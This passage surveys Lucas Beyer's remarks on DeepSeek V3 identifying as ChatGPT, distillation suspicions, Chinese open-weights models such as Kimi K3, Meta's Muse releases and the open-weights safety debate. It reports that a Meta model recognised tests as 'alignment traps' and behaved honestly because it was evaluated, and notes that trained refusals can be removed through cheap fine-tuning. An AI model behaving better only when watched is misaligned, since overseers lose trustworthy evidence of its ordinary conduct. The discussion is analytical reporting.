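TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* (2024) supports the observation. When journalists tried V3 for the article, it also identified itself as ChatGPT, and it gave instructions for OpenAI's programming interface when they asked about DeepSeek's. The rate of five out of eight is less certain. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%, and a differently worded question might change it.

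Beyer's conclusion about the training data is reasonable if readers take "rough" and "some" seriously. V3 must have learned from text that connects an AI assistant with the name ChatGPT, but the result gives almost no indication of how much of this text there was. A model uses a narrow part of what it has learned to answer a question about its identity, so a very small share of 14.8 trillion tokens could be enough to produce the wrong name most of the time.

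It is also unclear how the text got there. DeepSeek could have collected ChatGPT's answers on purpose, which would be distillation and would probably break OpenAI's terms. It could also have used a public dataset containing such answers, or picked them up from the web, which was full of them by 2024. Mowshowitz pointed out that AI systems' claims to be GPT-4 are all over the internet, so the wrong name suggests poor filtering but does not prove direct training on another model's answers. Google's Gemini made a similar mistake when users asked in Mandarin, sometimes identifying itself as a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu.

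Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told TechCrunch that models accidentally trained on ChatGPT's output would not necessarily reproduce messages specific to OpenAI, and that she would not be surprised if DeepSeek had partly distilled OpenAI's models. TechCrunch thought a lot of ChatGPT text had probably ended up in the training data, but did not establish how.

Others at OpenAI and elsewhere went further than Beyer, whose post did not accuse DeepSeek of copying or of breaking OpenAI's terms. On the day of Beyer's post, Altman wrote on X that it is relatively easy to copy something that you know works, which TechCrunch took as a dig at DeepSeek. In January, Baker said DeepSeek probably could not have trained R1 without access to GPT-4o. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data through distillation. Hassabis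 said DeepSeek seemed to have relied on some Western models.

It does not mention training costs either, but the origin of the data affects how to interpret them. If DeepSeek trained V3 on ChatGPT's answers, it benefited from work that OpenAI had paid for. The $5.576 million would leave out that expense too, though the number of GPU-hours would stay the same.

### January and February 2025

AINews' *not much happened today* (2025), the 29 January issue of a newsletter that summarises discussions on X, mentions Beyer twice, once about DeepSeek's use of GPUs and once about R1's reasoning. However, an AI model wrote the summaries, and they do not quote him.

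An earlier issue of AINews is a good reason not to rely on the newsletter's summaries. The issue, *not much happened today* (2024), covers 26 and 27 December and credits Beyer and another user with exploring how prompts could stop models from revealing their training origins. In the surviving post, Beyer does nearly the opposite, using a model's answer to learn about its training. The summary is badly wrong if it refers to this post, but it may refer to a different one.

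Beyer's Bluesky post about DeepSeek's refusal to discuss Xi Jinping also dates from early 2025. If safety fine-tuning caused the refusals, anyone who downloaded the weights would get them too, whereas a filter on DeepSeek's website would affect only people who used the site. Reddit users reported conflicting results in late January, according to the 28 January issue of AINews. One ran the full model on their own hardware and still got a censored answer. Another used V3 through an outside provider and concluded that the censorship was in DeepSeek's web interface.

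## Beyer on open releases and Chinese labs, March 2025 to December 2026

Beyer remained active on X after February 2025, but no dated comment of his from March 2025 onwards has surfaced on a model or paper from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, ByteDance or Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models. He may well have made some, since old X posts are hard to search. In those months, Chinese open-weights models came close to the best closed ones. Meta, his new employer, stopped releasing the weights of its main models, then partly reversed that decision.

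### "Vision in the Age of LLMs"

In 2026 Beyer gave a lecture at ETH Zurich titled "Vision in the Age of LLMs". No recording or transcript has surfaced, so what he said there, if anything, about open models and published training methods is unknown.

He had used the same title on 2 September 2024, while at Google, for a talk to TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. The abstract in TII's *AI Seminar Series* (2024) covers his group's work, mainly SigLIP and the PaLI models. He planned to add reinforcement learning for vision models and a paper on cultural diversity if time allowed. The abstract does not mention Chinese labs or the case for releasing weights. A 2026 lecture could easily have differed, because R1 and most of the Chinese models people now compare with closed ones came out after the TII talk.

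### Chinese open models after R1

DeepSeek was one of several Chinese labs releasing weights. Alibaba had been developing Qwen long before R1, and developers around the world use it, according to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began releasing the weights of some of its flagship models.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights later that month. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 came first on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tied with Sol on general text. People don't always vote for correct answers, but Interconnects' *Kimi K3* also placed the model third overall, behind Fable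 5 and Sol. Interconnects adds that Chinese labs have far less computing power than American ones, although they can put a larger share of it into training.

Moonshot published a technical report and some of its software with K3's weights, including a library for communication between chips. Latent Space's *Much ado about Open Weights* (2026) calls the package a fairly complete recipe for training and running large agent models, but readers noticed that the report left out the number of training tokens. DeepSeek had published that number for V3, so outsiders could check its GPU-hours. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so training took roughly 620 billion operations per token, but nobody outside Moonshot can calculate the total without the token count.

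K3 is also much harder to use than the models Beyer helped release. It has 2.8 trillion weights, more than 900 times as many as PaliGemma, and the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even in a compressed format. One team preparing to host it calculated that a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips would not have enough memory. A university group that could fine-tune PaliGemma in an afternoon would need a small data centre to do the same with K3.

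Estimates of the remaining gap vary. In May 2026, Brand and Lambert reported in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had evaluated DeepSeek V4 and found that open models trailed the American frontier by a growing margin.

Moonshot's own benchmark results later in the year were more favorable. Its newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Willison (2026) noted when the model launched. The model's weights were not yet open at launch, because Moonshot sold access first and promised to release them by 4 November.

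### Meta closes its models and opens some again

Meta formed its Superintelligence Labs around the time it hired Beyer. The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 without downloadable weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

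The first one, a model with 30 billion weights called Muse Glimmer, followed in August, and Meta promised to release the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) also describes a long essay in which Zuckerberg set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their models proprietary. In October Meta launched its best models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as closed products. A few days later, on 15 October, it released the weights of Muse Spark Open.

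Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, called the model "the most capable US open-weight model to date" (The Straits Times, *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*, 2026). Lambert, an independent commentator, also considered it the strongest American open model by a wide margin, but weaker than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026). Meta also claimed that the model beat leading Chinese models in some cases, which is compatible with Lambert's ranking if those cases were individual tests.

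Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta gave it extra safety training before the release. It scored lower than the closed Muse Spark 1.3, and many observers suspected that the safety training had damaged it. Lambert thought it was more likely a version of the older Muse Spark 1.2, in which case the training had lowered its score on Artificial Analysis' index by only about one point. The PaliGemma paper had called for a clearer separation of base models and fine-tunes to make this kind of question easier to answer. Outsiders could have measured the effect directly with the weights from before the safety training.

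The licence is more restrictive than the one DeepSeek chose for R1, and so is Moonshot's for K3.

| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Who must display the model's name |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Kimi K3 | Large hosting companies with over $20 million a year in revenue | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Muse Spark Open | Companies with over $20 million a month in revenue across the whole business | Any product that uses the model |

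Meta's terms also include a list of acceptable uses and cover the model's outputs, so developers can't be sure they're allowed to train another model on those outputs. Google's terms for PaliGemma had a similar clause. Meta's clause fits poorly with Zuckerberg's essay, which contrasted Meta with companies that had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

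No known source documents a role for Beyer in any of the Muse releases. He works for the company, but its decisions to close Muse Spark and to open a version of it are not evidence of his own opinion.

### The safety dispute

The main safety objection to open weights rests on the fact that a developer cannot take them back. If people misuse a closed model, the company can block their accounts, change the model or switch it off. It can't do this once people have downloaded the weights. A licence can require users to delete their copies, as Google's does for PaliGemma, but someone planning a crime will not comply. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz makes the related complaint that DeepSeek skimped on safety testing and released its model "irrevocably" as soon as it was viable.

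Users can also remove the safeguards. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave them out. Others are refusals that the model learned during safety fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning can weaken or erase these refusals because it changes the same weights. This takes far less computing than building a model. All of V3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took less than 0.2% of its GPU-hours, and removing refusals is a much narrower task.

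Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra training because of the missing screening programs, so that the model would resist misuse when people run it without other safeguards. Meta still recommends adding safeguards but cannot make anyone do so. If the trained refusals turn out to be easy to remove, Meta cannot fix the copies people already have.

Supporters of open weights reply that outsiders can study a model properly only if they have it. As a small example, when DeepSeek refused to discuss Xi Jinping, people could look for the cause by running the model away from the company's website. With a closed model, they could only have asked questions through the company's own service. But weights don't reveal everything, and Blankvoort and Dingemanse still found DeepSeek's models too closed for serious auditing.

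Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a more urgent version of the argument in July 2026, after an intrusion at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Latent Space, he said that a closed model had blocked essential forensic work and that an open-weights model had helped contain the attack. A model trained to refuse hacking requests can plausibly hinder people investigating a hack. But this is one incident, and Huang's company sells the chips that open models run on. Closed labs could also address the problem by giving vetted defenders a version that refuses less. The labs would then decide who counts as a defender, which is part of what supporters of open weights object to.

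They also argue that open weights spread control over AI beyond a few companies. Few organisations have the hardware to run K3 themselves, but at least ten companies offered it on the day the weights came out. If one of them raised its prices or dropped the model, customers could switch to another. Lower prices are a large part of the appeal. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said cheaper models could handle many routine tasks for up to 50 times less.

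Anthropic, which had not signed an open letter in favour of open models, said in July 2026 that it had never advocated a ban on them. It wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with chip controls on China and measures against large-scale distillation. Testing before release matters more for open weights because the developer cannot withdraw them afterwards.

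A model may behave better when it recognises a test. The Decoder reported that the original Muse Spark often labelled test scenarios "alignment traps" and gave being evaluated as a reason to behave honestly. If Lambert is right about where Muse Spark Open came from, it is closely related to that model. Good test results would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, though outside researchers can now examine the weights.

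Krikorian told Axios that American labs would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they feared the competition. According to a summary in Latent Space, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for restrictions, and that Google and Meta were among the companies opposing them. OpenAI nevertheless signed the open letter.

Beyer has therefore worked for companies on both sides. His closest known contribution to the debate is the short piece on safety fine-tuning that he mentioned in early 2025. No traceable statement of his addresses the objection that released weights cannot be recalled, or the replies to it.
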